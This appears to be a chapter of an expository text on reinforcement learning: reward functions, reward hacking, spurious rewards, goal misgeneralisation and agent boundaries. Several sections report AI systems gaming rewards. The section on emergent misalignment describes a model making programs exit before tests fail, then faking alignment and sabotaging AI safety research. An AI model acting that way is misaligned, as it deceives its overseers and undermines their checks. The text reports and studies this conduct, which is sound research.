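In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues call the reward hypothesis the third dogma, though they say it is hardly one, because Sutton offered it as a hypothesis to organise research. They want researchers to abandon the other two dogmas but treat this one with more nuance. They object that a designer who writes down a Markov reward function forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, often without noticing. They most doubt completeness, because some values may be incomparable, and independence, because it excludes many attitudes to risk. They recommend that designers know what they give up by using a reward and consider other ways of describing goals.

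Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, develop this suggestion by comparing rewards to language. In linguistics, syntax is the form of an expression and semantics is its meaning. They treat rewards as syntax, and the preference between policies that a reward function produces as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since a designer could double every reward without changing which policies are better. Two different reward functions can therefore mean the same thing, as two sentences can. In their terms, a potential-based bonus changes the wording of a goal but not what it implies about the best behaviour.

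Goals with the same meaning may differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho compare two nearly equivalent goals, eating out less and cooking at home more. It is easier to start planning one dish than to think of all the restaurants to avoid. A goal is more useful to a machine if it allows dynamic programming, which computes the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. The table gives part of their comparison.

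| Way of describing a goal | Example | Allows dynamic programming? | Range compared with Markov reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | One point for each clean plate | Yes | The same |
| Constrained | Earn as much as possible within an energy limit | Yes | Greater |
| Lexicographic | Safety first, then speed | No | Greater |
| Satisficing | Find any option that is good enough | Unknown | Greater |
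| Temporal logic | Collect the post, then go to the office, and never enter the laboratory | Yes | Greater |

The comparison depends on what counts as Markov reward. Abel and Ho list average reward as having a greater range than Markov reward, whereas Bowling and colleagues' theorem covers it, because they allow discounts of 1. Even when another formalism has a greater range, a designer can sometimes still express its goals through rewards. Many temporal-logic goals can be expressed this way by adding a small memory, such as a switch that records whether the robot has collected the post.

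Abel and Ho still expect any account of goals to come down to some kind of preference, so they are proposing alternatives to reward, not to preference. They think researchers have mostly started from rewards and chosen rules for adding them up that make values easy to compute. Starting from preferences would first require asking how long a description a goal needs and how hard it is to work out what the goal implies. Researchers have studied these questions much less.

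## How far a fixed reward decides what is learned

Even if a reward function expresses the designer's goal exactly, an agent that learns from it may do something else. The reward function, together with the environment and the discount factor, determines which policies are optimal. It doesn't determine which policy training will find, because most learning rules don't reach an optimal one. It also doesn't determine what the agent will do in situations that never came up in training, where it received no reward.

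### Rewards with the same best policies

Many reward functions have exactly the same optimal policies. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant makes no difference, for example, and neither does a potential-based bonus. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of such changes for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. To make one, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state s, to serve as the state's new value. Then choose a new reward R for which

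E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, where s′ is the next state. The two sides must be equal if a was an optimal action under the old reward, and unequal if it wasn't. This recipe produces every reward function that has the same optimal policies as the old one, and no others.

The inequality doesn't determine how much worse a bad action is. In the dishwashing example, hurrying gains 10 points an hour but breaks a plate every four hours. The best policy is to work slowly whether the penalty for a broken plate is 50 points or 5,000, but hurrying loses a net 2.5 points an hour with the smaller penalty and 1,240 with the larger. Since learning algorithms often miss the best policy, Skalse and colleagues suggest it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies.

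In an endless task, adding a constant c to the reward at every step also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because every policy's return rises by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ).

If the task can end, adding a constant to every reward can reverse the best behaviour. Suppose an agent loses 1 point a step until it reaches an exit five steps away, and γ is 0.9. Leaving directly returns −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴), or about −4.1, and staying forever returns −10. The designer then adds 2 to the reward for every step, perhaps to avoid negative numbers, so that −1 becomes +1. Leaving directly now returns about 4.1 and staying forever returns 10, so the best policy is never to leave.

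The constant is a potential-based bonus with the same potential, −c/(1 − γ), in every state. Such a bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if its potential is 0 once the task has ended, and this one's isn't. The designer could fix this by continuing to give the agent 2 per step after it leaves. Leaving would then return about 15.9 and beat staying by the original 5.9 points.

Because of this freedom, an observer who watches an agent behave perfectly can't tell which of these reward functions it is maximising. A person's comparisons between short pieces of behaviour are more informative. If she makes more mistakes when their returns are close, her error rate shows how much the returns differ. On a standard model, she picks the better piece 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited data of this kind would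 determine every reward except those for impossible events. Comparisons without mistakes would reveal less, because they give only the order of the returns.

A learned reward can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose a lever opens one of two hatches with equal probability. A reward of 0 for the left hatch and 10 for the right makes pulling the lever worth 5. Swapping the two rewards gives the same value, so the agent's choices can't show which reward function is correct. If someone rewires the lever so that it always opens the right hatch, pulling it is worth 10 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the probabilities of reaching each next state change, a reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly may give any value to an action in the new one.

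### When one reward can stand in for another

Designers often can't write down the reward they want, so they use a proxy reward that they hope is close enough. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores higher on the proxy but gets worse at what the designer wanted. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is impossible. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ has

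J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. In other words, the functions rank the two policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, an agent can never lose true reward by gaining proxy reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any plan that cleans more of those two rooms cleans at least as many rooms in total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic more than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. Whether a proxy can safely treat the rooms as equal depends on their true values. Such a proxy is unhackable if the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable,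 because it rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, more than cleaning the kitchen alone.

The safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act randomly. For example, under the proxy that ignores only the kitchen, a robot whose only action is to clean the attic with probability 0.5 earns 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns less from the proxy, 0, but is worth more to the owner, 1.

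Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. They prove that if an agent may use any stochastic policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless one sum is constant or both increase in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that are close to optimal for the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, because small changes are still possible among them. For any finite set of policies that differ in how often they take each action in each state, however, some useful unhackable proxy exists.

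This is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A proxy counts as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only about a policy that no training run would find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The proxy wouldn't reward this, but the disagreement doesn't matter in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, which compares the agent with a base policy such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

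### A medical checklist

By that definition, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a clear case. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. A second model checked each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria met. The researchers measured coverage, the score on criteria of the kind that training rewarded, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that practising clinicians had written, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

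When the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. If ten criteria count equally, an answer that omits the emergency referral but meets six easy ones beats an answer with the referral and two others. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria. Edits to the untrained model's answers revealed this incentive before any training. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

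They then changed one thing at a time.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, each of which counts only if all its criteria are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
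| Rewritten groups, with faults that cancel a group's credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how a reward combines its parts can matter as much as what the parts are. But every trained model in the table scored lower than the untrained one on the clinicians' criteria. A penalty for departing from the starting model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. In writing tasks, however, training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. A language model did all the scoring, so the results don't establish how a doctor would rate the answers.

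### Random rewards that raised test scores

The medical model learned what it was rewarded for, but in other experiments the reward seemed hardly to matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with a lot of mathematics in its training data, on mathematical problems with five different rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test.

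| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer the model had given most often | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Other models responded differently. OLMo2 improved substantially only with the correct reward, and most Llama models gained little or got worse with uninformative ones. The correct reward also had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions were newer than the models. The other rewards changed Qwen's score there by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

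Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often wrote Python code in its reasoning, though it couldn't run the code. Code appeared in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with useless rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training may therefore have encouraged a good habit that the model already had. But this can explain only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the score by 11.5 points, to 60.9%, whereas training with the random reward raised it by 21.4 points.

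It is puzzling that random rewards can encourage any habit. The learning rule was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model answers each question several times and then becomes more likely to give the answers that earned more than the group's average. When rewards are random, each answer is as likely to be above the average as below it, so the changes to the model should cancel out.

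In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits each update in GRPO. With a limit of 20%, an update stops changing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) once it has risen or fallen by a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach the lower one. A token with a probability of 0.02 stops rising at 0.024. Random rewards can therefore push the model towards whatever it already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math included writing code.

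*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the gain arose because Qwen's training data already contained the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this debate and reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for the parts that retrieve memorised answers. But it assumes that the model had memorised every question it got wrong before training and right afterwards, which is part of what the paper sets out to explain.

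Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, consider the effect of clipping too small to explain the gain from random rewards, and also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. They point to the strength of the starting model. A stronger model suffers less from random rewards because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. A coin toss rewards about one wrong answer if the model gets 14 of 16 right, and about six if it gets 4 right.

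Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this by giving two models the same answers and the same random rewards to learn from. The first was OLMo-2 at the end of pre-training, which uses mostly web text. The second was a later version of OLMo-2 that had also trained briefly on more selective data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which neither could have memorised, the first scored 2.5% and the second 13.5%. Each learned from both sets of answers in 16 runs.

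| Whose answers they learned from | Average gain, first model | Average gain, second model | Best final score, first model | Best final score, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first model's | 0.6 | 4.5 | 9.5% | 80.0% |
| The second model's | 2.9 | 13.7 | 14.0% | 57.0% |

The second model gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't be the whole explanation. The top row is weaker evidence than it looks because one of the 16 runs, which went from 13.5% to 80.0%, accounts for nearly all of the average gain of 4.5 points. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The bottom row doesn't depend on a single run. Picking out the best run also requires the correct answers, so a result chosen that way doesn't show learning without any information about correctness.

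Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. A later version of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematical problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contained no answers, but it brought out the behaviour that training then strengthened.

The effect of partly wrong rewards also varies between models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers used for rewards with the model's own most frequent mistakes. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama did worse once half were wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems. Llama learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones, which suggests it was memorising them.

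### Goals that training could not tell apart

An agent can earn nearly all the available reward in training and still learn something other than the intended goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent could still avoid the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

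This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the end" produced the same reward in every training level, so reward alone could not determine which one the agent learned. That had to depend on something else, such as which behaviour the network could learn more easily. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

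Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind collected further examples the same year. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could follow an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed this partner and kept losing points, though it could have done better by exploring. It had learned to follow its partner, which worked as well in training as learning to find the right order.

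In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues, including Turner, examined a network that had learned to find cheese in the top right-hand part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, depending on the layout. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and by changing them they could partly steer the agent to other places. The network therefore had several goals that depended on the situation, and it would be misleading to say it learned the corner instead of the cheese.

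In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a remedy that focuses training on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning a large gap between what it earned and the most it could have earned. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so training on average reward hardly corrects it. But its regret in that one level is the whole value of the coin, so a method that looks for high regret will keep returning to that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent that nearly maximises average reward can misgeneralise in this way, and that an agent that nearly minimises its worst regret can't. In simulated grids, methods based on regret did better than training on random levels but still sometimes failed. They also work only if somebody has allowed for levels with the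 coin in an unusual place.

### Whether reward becomes the agent's aim

If an agent can learn to seek the end of the level instead of the coin, it can also learn to seek the coin instead of the reward. Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people too readily assume that a trained agent wants reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over the task when it can get only one of them. An agent trained to eat pizza, for example, would have to give up the pizza for the reward.

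His argument is about what reward does during learning. In a simple policy-gradient method, the weights θ change after each action a in a state s by the rule

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the return that followed, b is a typical return and α is the step size. The last term is the direction that makes the action likelier. Reward therefore determines how strongly the agent repeats what it did. It need not be among the agent's observations, and the agent need not have any concept of it. The rule also strengthens only actions that the agent has taken. Suppose a button would give it an enormous reward, but it presses the button with a probability of one in a billion at each step. In a million steps of training, there is about a 0.1% chance that it will press the button even once. An agent that never does so can become very good at getting pizza without ever learning to want the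 button.

Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without a model of the environment. This excludes agents that plan, such as the simulated bird that hunted for worms, or Ring and Orseau's idealised agents, which would use the delusion box without having tried it. Such agents aim at reward because their designers built them to pursue it.

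Critics also object that training can produce a reward optimiser even with the methods Turner had in mind. If an agent can often earn reward without doing the task, and sometimes does, the rule above strengthens that behaviour. A language model trained on thousands of tasks with different graders might learn a general habit of working out what each grader checks. Some critics take reward hacking by current models as evidence that this has already happened, but a model that had learned only to make tests pass would cheat in the same way.

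A related reply is that it matters whether the agent keeps learning. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* separates the outcomes an agent tries to bring about from the measure that teaches it which outcomes to pursue. If training stops before release, the measure no longer shapes the agent, which can keep pursuing coins after they stop bringing reward. An agent that never stops learning, as Sutton wants, keeps adjusting its aims to its reward, so it would eventually stop collecting the coins. Turner's argument therefore shows that an agent can learn from reward without coming to want it, but not that agents never come to want it, particularly if they plan, keep learning or often encounter cases where reward doesn't match the task.

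### The same cheating with different consequences

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, examines how reward hacking affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make the program exit before any test could fail, so that it appeared to have passed. The model learned to cheat very often.

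The model also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of its responses in one test, and sabotaged research on AI safety in 12% of cases in another. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), which quotes the study, adds that the model cooperated with hackers and framed colleagues.

The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that described cheating as acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and the cheating were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. The most likely explanation is what the model had learned from text before this training. In that text, people who break rules in one way often break them in others,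 but people who do what they have permission to do usually don't. Without the added line, training strengthened cheating as a kind of wrongdoing, and the model generalised to other kinds.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in some levels made the two possible goals earn different rewards. The line in the prompt changed no rewards, yet it had a large effect on how the model behaved elsewhere. It may not be a dependable remedy, because in related experiments Anthropic researchers found it hard to predict which prompts would work, and more training sometimes weakened the effect. In the November study, the researchers also taught the model about cheating beforehand, so their results don't show how often such behaviour would arise without that teaching.

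### How much was due to the reward

The reward doesn't determine a fixed share of what is learned, because its effect depends on the agent's other parts. The clearest example comes from Mao and colleagues, who trained one network from several starting points. Early in pre-training, correct rewards raised its arithmetic score by 0.4 points on average and random rewards raised it by 0.5. At the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. The advantage of correct rewards over random ones therefore grew from nothing to about 75 points, with the same rewards, task and learning rule. From a slightly later starting point, random rewards alone raised the score by 26.8 points, although only four of eight runs improved greatly and most later versions gained much less.

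Training Qwen2.5-Math with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by only 7.7 points more than training it with random rewards. The rest of the gain came from what the model had already learned and how training brought it out, perhaps through clipping. Researchers still disagree about how much of it was memorization. The reward had much more influence on the medical model. Combining the same criteria differently changed its appropriateness score by 9 to 11 points, while changing the length limit or the weights changed it by about 1 point.

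Reward has the most influence on what an agent learns when the agent already produces both better and worse behaviour and the better behaviour earns more. Reward can't strengthen behaviour that the agent never produces. When two behaviours earn the same reward, as they did in CoinRun, which one the agent learns depends on the starting model, the learning rule and the training situations. A designer who wants the agent to learn a particular goal therefore has to choose the training situations as carefully as the reward, so that pursuing any other goal earns less.

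## What the choice of interface decides

Rewards and training situations can affect an agent only through its interface, meaning its possible actions and observations. A designer who chooses an interface also decides where the agent ends and its environment begins. That decision limits what the agent can improve by learning and affects how long learning takes.

### Where the agent ends

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto treat anything that the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's motors therefore usually lie outside the agent. The robot's program can send a motor any voltage, but how far the wheel turns also depends on the battery, the load and the floor. The sensors lie outside too, and so does the computation of the reward, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot. If the agent could set its reward at will, it would have nothing to learn. The agent may still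 be able to reach the chip through its actions. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, but the agent may know how things beyond it work and still face a hard problem, just as someone who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube turns can still find it hard to solve.

The designer also has to choose the level at which the agent acts. Suppose a delivery robot's actions are destinations, and separate software drives it there. If the software takes 60 seconds for a trip that could take 40, the agent can learn which trips to make, but it can't save the extra 20 seconds. If its actions are motor commands, it can learn to drive faster, but at ten commands a second, a 40-second trip requires 400 choices instead of one.

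The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick that can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 note *What is an agent?* uses this example to argue that several boundaries between agent and environment can be plausible at once. Gupta's *The Agent-Environment Boundary* suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift as an agent gains control over its environment and understands it better.

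Giving a light sensor to the agent that chose between two doors raised the reward it could earn. If the agent had already had the sensor, redrawing the boundary between agent and environment to reclassify it would have changed some of the quantities theorists use to describe the agent, but not the agent's behaviour.

### One program with two value functions

A program that plays arcade games usually shrinks each screen to a lower resolution before its network estimates the value of each action. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that one can count the shrinking as part of either the environment or the agent. The program plays the same way in both cases, but the correct value of an action depends on whether a state is the full screen or the small one, because that value is an average over everything that might follow from the state.

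In Jiang's smallest example, situations A and B are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The agent cannot tell them apart, so it must give both the same estimate, 0.5. If the boundary between agent and environment places the merging of A and B inside the agent, the correct values are 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong in both situations. If the merging is part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and 0.5 is its correct value.

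This affects what a theorem can promise. With unlimited data, a standard guarantee for this kind of learner is

reward ≥ best possible reward − 2√(squared error of the best available estimate)

The best possible average reward is 0.5 under both descriptions. When A and B count as one situation, the error is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. When they count as two, the squared error is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is worthless because the reward is never below 0. Jiang develops an alternative analysis that guarantees 0.5 under both descriptions. Its assumptions refer only to the functions the agent can represent and to averages over its data. Jiang doesn't recommend it for every purpose, since the usual assumptions make proofs easier.

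The optimal policy depends on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, but the expected return of a given policy from the start doesn't, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. On a computer, for example, the state can include the random-number generator, which makes every outcome predictable in principle. A policy that is optimal for that boundary may be useless to an agent that can't observe the generator.

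For example, suppose a player first chooses how to weight a coin, from 50% to 100% heads, and then has to call the toss. An expert who can see how the coin will land always calls correctly, so the weighting makes no difference to them. A learner who can't see this should weight the coin fully towards heads and call heads, but won't learn to do so from watching the expert win any number of games. Jiang applies this point to research in which networks learned to imitate a search program that could copy the whole memory of a game, including its random-number generator.

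An agent may also be unable to tell from its data which value function is correct. If every screen is slightly different, the agent sees each one only once. A reward that arrived half the time could be random, or it could depend on details that differed between screens. Trying again from exactly the same state would show which, but that requires a simulator, and someone must decide what counts as the same state.

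### Very short time steps

The length of a time step is in practice part of the interface, because it determines how often the agent observes and acts. Shorter steps give finer control, but they also make the agent discount the future faster unless the designer raises the discount factor to compensate. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) shows that standard Q-learning fails with very short steps even after this correction.

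Q-learning chooses between actions by comparing their estimated values, and an action that lasts a hundredth of a second hardly affects the total reward. Suppose a good action earns 1 per second, a bad action earns nothing, and rewards lose 10% of their weight per second. An agent that takes the bad action for one step and the good one from then on loses only about 0.01 out of a total of roughly 10.

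| Length of a step | Value of the good action | Value of the bad action | Difference | Difference divided by step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 seconds | 9.50 | 9.49 | 0.01 | 1 |

With one-second steps, the agent can misestimate each action's value by 1% and still choose correctly, but with 0.01-second steps, the same error is about nine times the difference between the actions' values, so the choice is close to random. As the steps approach zero, all actions in a state approach the same value, and Q-learning can no longer use their values to choose between them.

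To solve this problem, Tallec and colleagues train one network to estimate the value of the state and another to estimate the quantity in the last column. That quantity is each action's advantage (its value minus the state's) divided by the length of the step, and it is −1 for the bad action in both rows. They also make the learning rates proportional to the length of the step, because otherwise a hundred times as many updates per second could change the networks a hundred times as fast.

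Exploration needs a correction too when an agent acts more often. An agent that picks left or right at random and pushes that way for a whole second will move somewhere. If it picks again every hundredth of a second, the pushes mostly cancel, and their average over the second is typically only a tenth of a full push. Each random action then has to last for several steps to take the agent anywhere new. OpenAI Five avoided most of these problems by acting only on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second.

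### What the agent keeps of its history

An agent could in principle base each action on everything it has observed, but a real one must work from a summary of limited size. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, criticises the field for modelling environments more than agents. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2022) models an agent whose memory has three parts. The aleatoric state summarises the agent's present situation, the epistemic state contains what it has learned about the environment, and the algorithmic state holds things like a clock reading or random numbers. In the simplified DQN, these would be the last M images, the network's weights with the stored experiences, and the random numbers used for exploration.

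After each step, a fixed function computes the agent's new memory from its old memory, the latest action and observation, and some randomness. The reward depends on the earlier history only through a summary called the aleatoric state. If a delivery robot's summary doesn't record whether it is carrying a parcel, the robot can't compute a reward that depends on the parcel unless its latest observation shows whether it has one.

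Dong and colleagues analyse a form of Q-learning that starts with optimistic estimates, so the agent tries actions it knows little about. Its discount factor rises as it learns, which gives more weight to later rewards. They prove that the agent's long-run loss per step is at most a constant multiple of the distortion, which measures how badly the summary misrepresents the values of actions. Suppose ringing a doorbell is worth 10 to a robot with a parcel and 0 to one without. If the summary doesn't distinguish these situations, the robot has one estimate for both, and it must be wrong by at least 5 in one of them.

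Recording one more yes-or-no fact removes that error but doubles the number of states, and recording twenty multiplies it by more than a million. In the theorem, learning time depends on the number of states in the summary and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy the agent can represent, not on the complexity of the environment. A simple agent can learn in reasonable time in a very complex world, but it may learn a poor policy, because the guarantee is weak when the distortion is large. A designer who expects a short run may do better with the coarser summary.

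Dong and colleagues take the summary as given. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup consider building it a substantial part of intelligent behaviour and think maximising reward is not enough to guide that work. They propose "coherence" between agent and environment as a further principle, but leave most of the theory to later work.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, by Lu and colleagues, counts how much information an agent needs. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 doors gives a reward of 1 each time the agent opens it, and the agent begins with no idea which. Identifying the door takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The agent may need far less information than a full description of its environment contains. If the other doors gave small rewards with various probabilities, the agent could ignore those rewards and would still need only the 10 bits that identify the best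 door.

How quickly the agent gets those 10 bits depends on its interface. If it can only open doors, its first attempt yields about 0.011 bits on average, and it will need about 512 attempts. If it can also ask which half of the remaining doors contains the right one, each answer yields a full bit, and it needs ten questions. Lu and colleagues express this as an information ratio Γ, the square of the reward the agent expects to lose in a step divided by the bits it gains. The total loss over T steps is then at most about

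√(Γ × bits needed × T)

Γ is about 90 for the first attempt at opening doors and 1 for asking questions. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is about 950 for opening doors and 100 for asking questions, while the actual losses are about 511 and 10. The bound is loose in both cases, but it correctly shows a large advantage for questions. It also shows why an agent should sometimes choose an action that earns nothing, such as asking a question here.

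### Traces that replace memory

An agent with little memory can do better if its surroundings preserve information. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. If a reader folds down the corner of a page, seeing the fold later guarantees that she once saw the page unfolded. The paper proves that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about the next observation.

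To test this idea, Martin and colleagues had agents search for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Every square had its own faint pattern of noise, and the agent saw the squares around it but not the walls. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In some versions, the shortest path was visible on the floor. They trained simple Q-learning agents with 16 to 576 weights per action, using 30 random starting settings for each size, and also trained small neural networks.

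An agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward with the path than one with 64 weights did without it. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced up to 48 weights per action. Without a path, the simple agents couldn't reach the goal with fewer than 256 weights.

It isn't clear that these results are about memory. In the simple agents, fewer weights also meant a smaller field of view, so the comparison changed the sensor as well as the capacity. The researchers also drew the shortest path, so it was more like a signpost than a record of the agent's past. Even a random path or a set of landmarks helped some agents, perhaps only by making places easier to tell apart.

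The last experiment is closer to ordinary memory. The agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. With the trail, an agent with 256 weights did at least as well as a larger agent without one, and the difference passed the statistical test. The effect was clear only at that size. At 400 weights, the evidence was weaker and did not pass. The reward did not encourage the agents to leave or use a trail, so the effect came from the environment and the learning rule together. The neural networks that stored past experiences couldn't learn well while the trail kept changing.

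### One model and two harnesses

Language models have a similar interface, software called a harness, which passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and determines which parts of the history stay in its context, the text it can read at one time. Suppose a tester runs one model twice on a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The model scores 60% with the standard harness that the tester uses for every company's models, and 95% with a harness that uses the developer's own features for managing context.

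Because only the harness changed, a gap that large would be strong evidence that an interface can hide much of what a model can do. It wouldn't show that the model had learned more in training between the two tests. It also wouldn't show how much the model learned during each game, since a model that works out a rule and then loses the record of it may fail in the same way as one that never worked it out. The second harness might not help a weaker model as much.

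Which score counts as the agent's depends on the question. To compare models from different companies, it makes sense to hold the harness constant and use the score of 60%. Someone who wants to know what a customer could do with the whole product should count the provider's context management as part of the agent and use the higher score, if the product includes the same features.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

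If an agent's boundary depends on someone's purpose, whether it counts as an agent may too. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does. The paper takes its definition of agency largely from *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and divides it into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. It argues that checking any of these conditions first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. Together, the four choices make up what the paper calls a reference frame.

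An observer can draw a thermostat's boundary around the temperature sensor and switch alone, or include the heater. This is the least persuasive part of the argument, since questions about two different systems may have two different answers. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and base their case on the other conditions as well.

**Source of action.** A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Under a causal test developed by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, an agent is roughly something that would act differently if its actions had different effects. They state that the result depends on which variables the observer includes in the model. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. If the model also includes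 an engineer who would notice the problem and rewire the thermostat, the two together pass.

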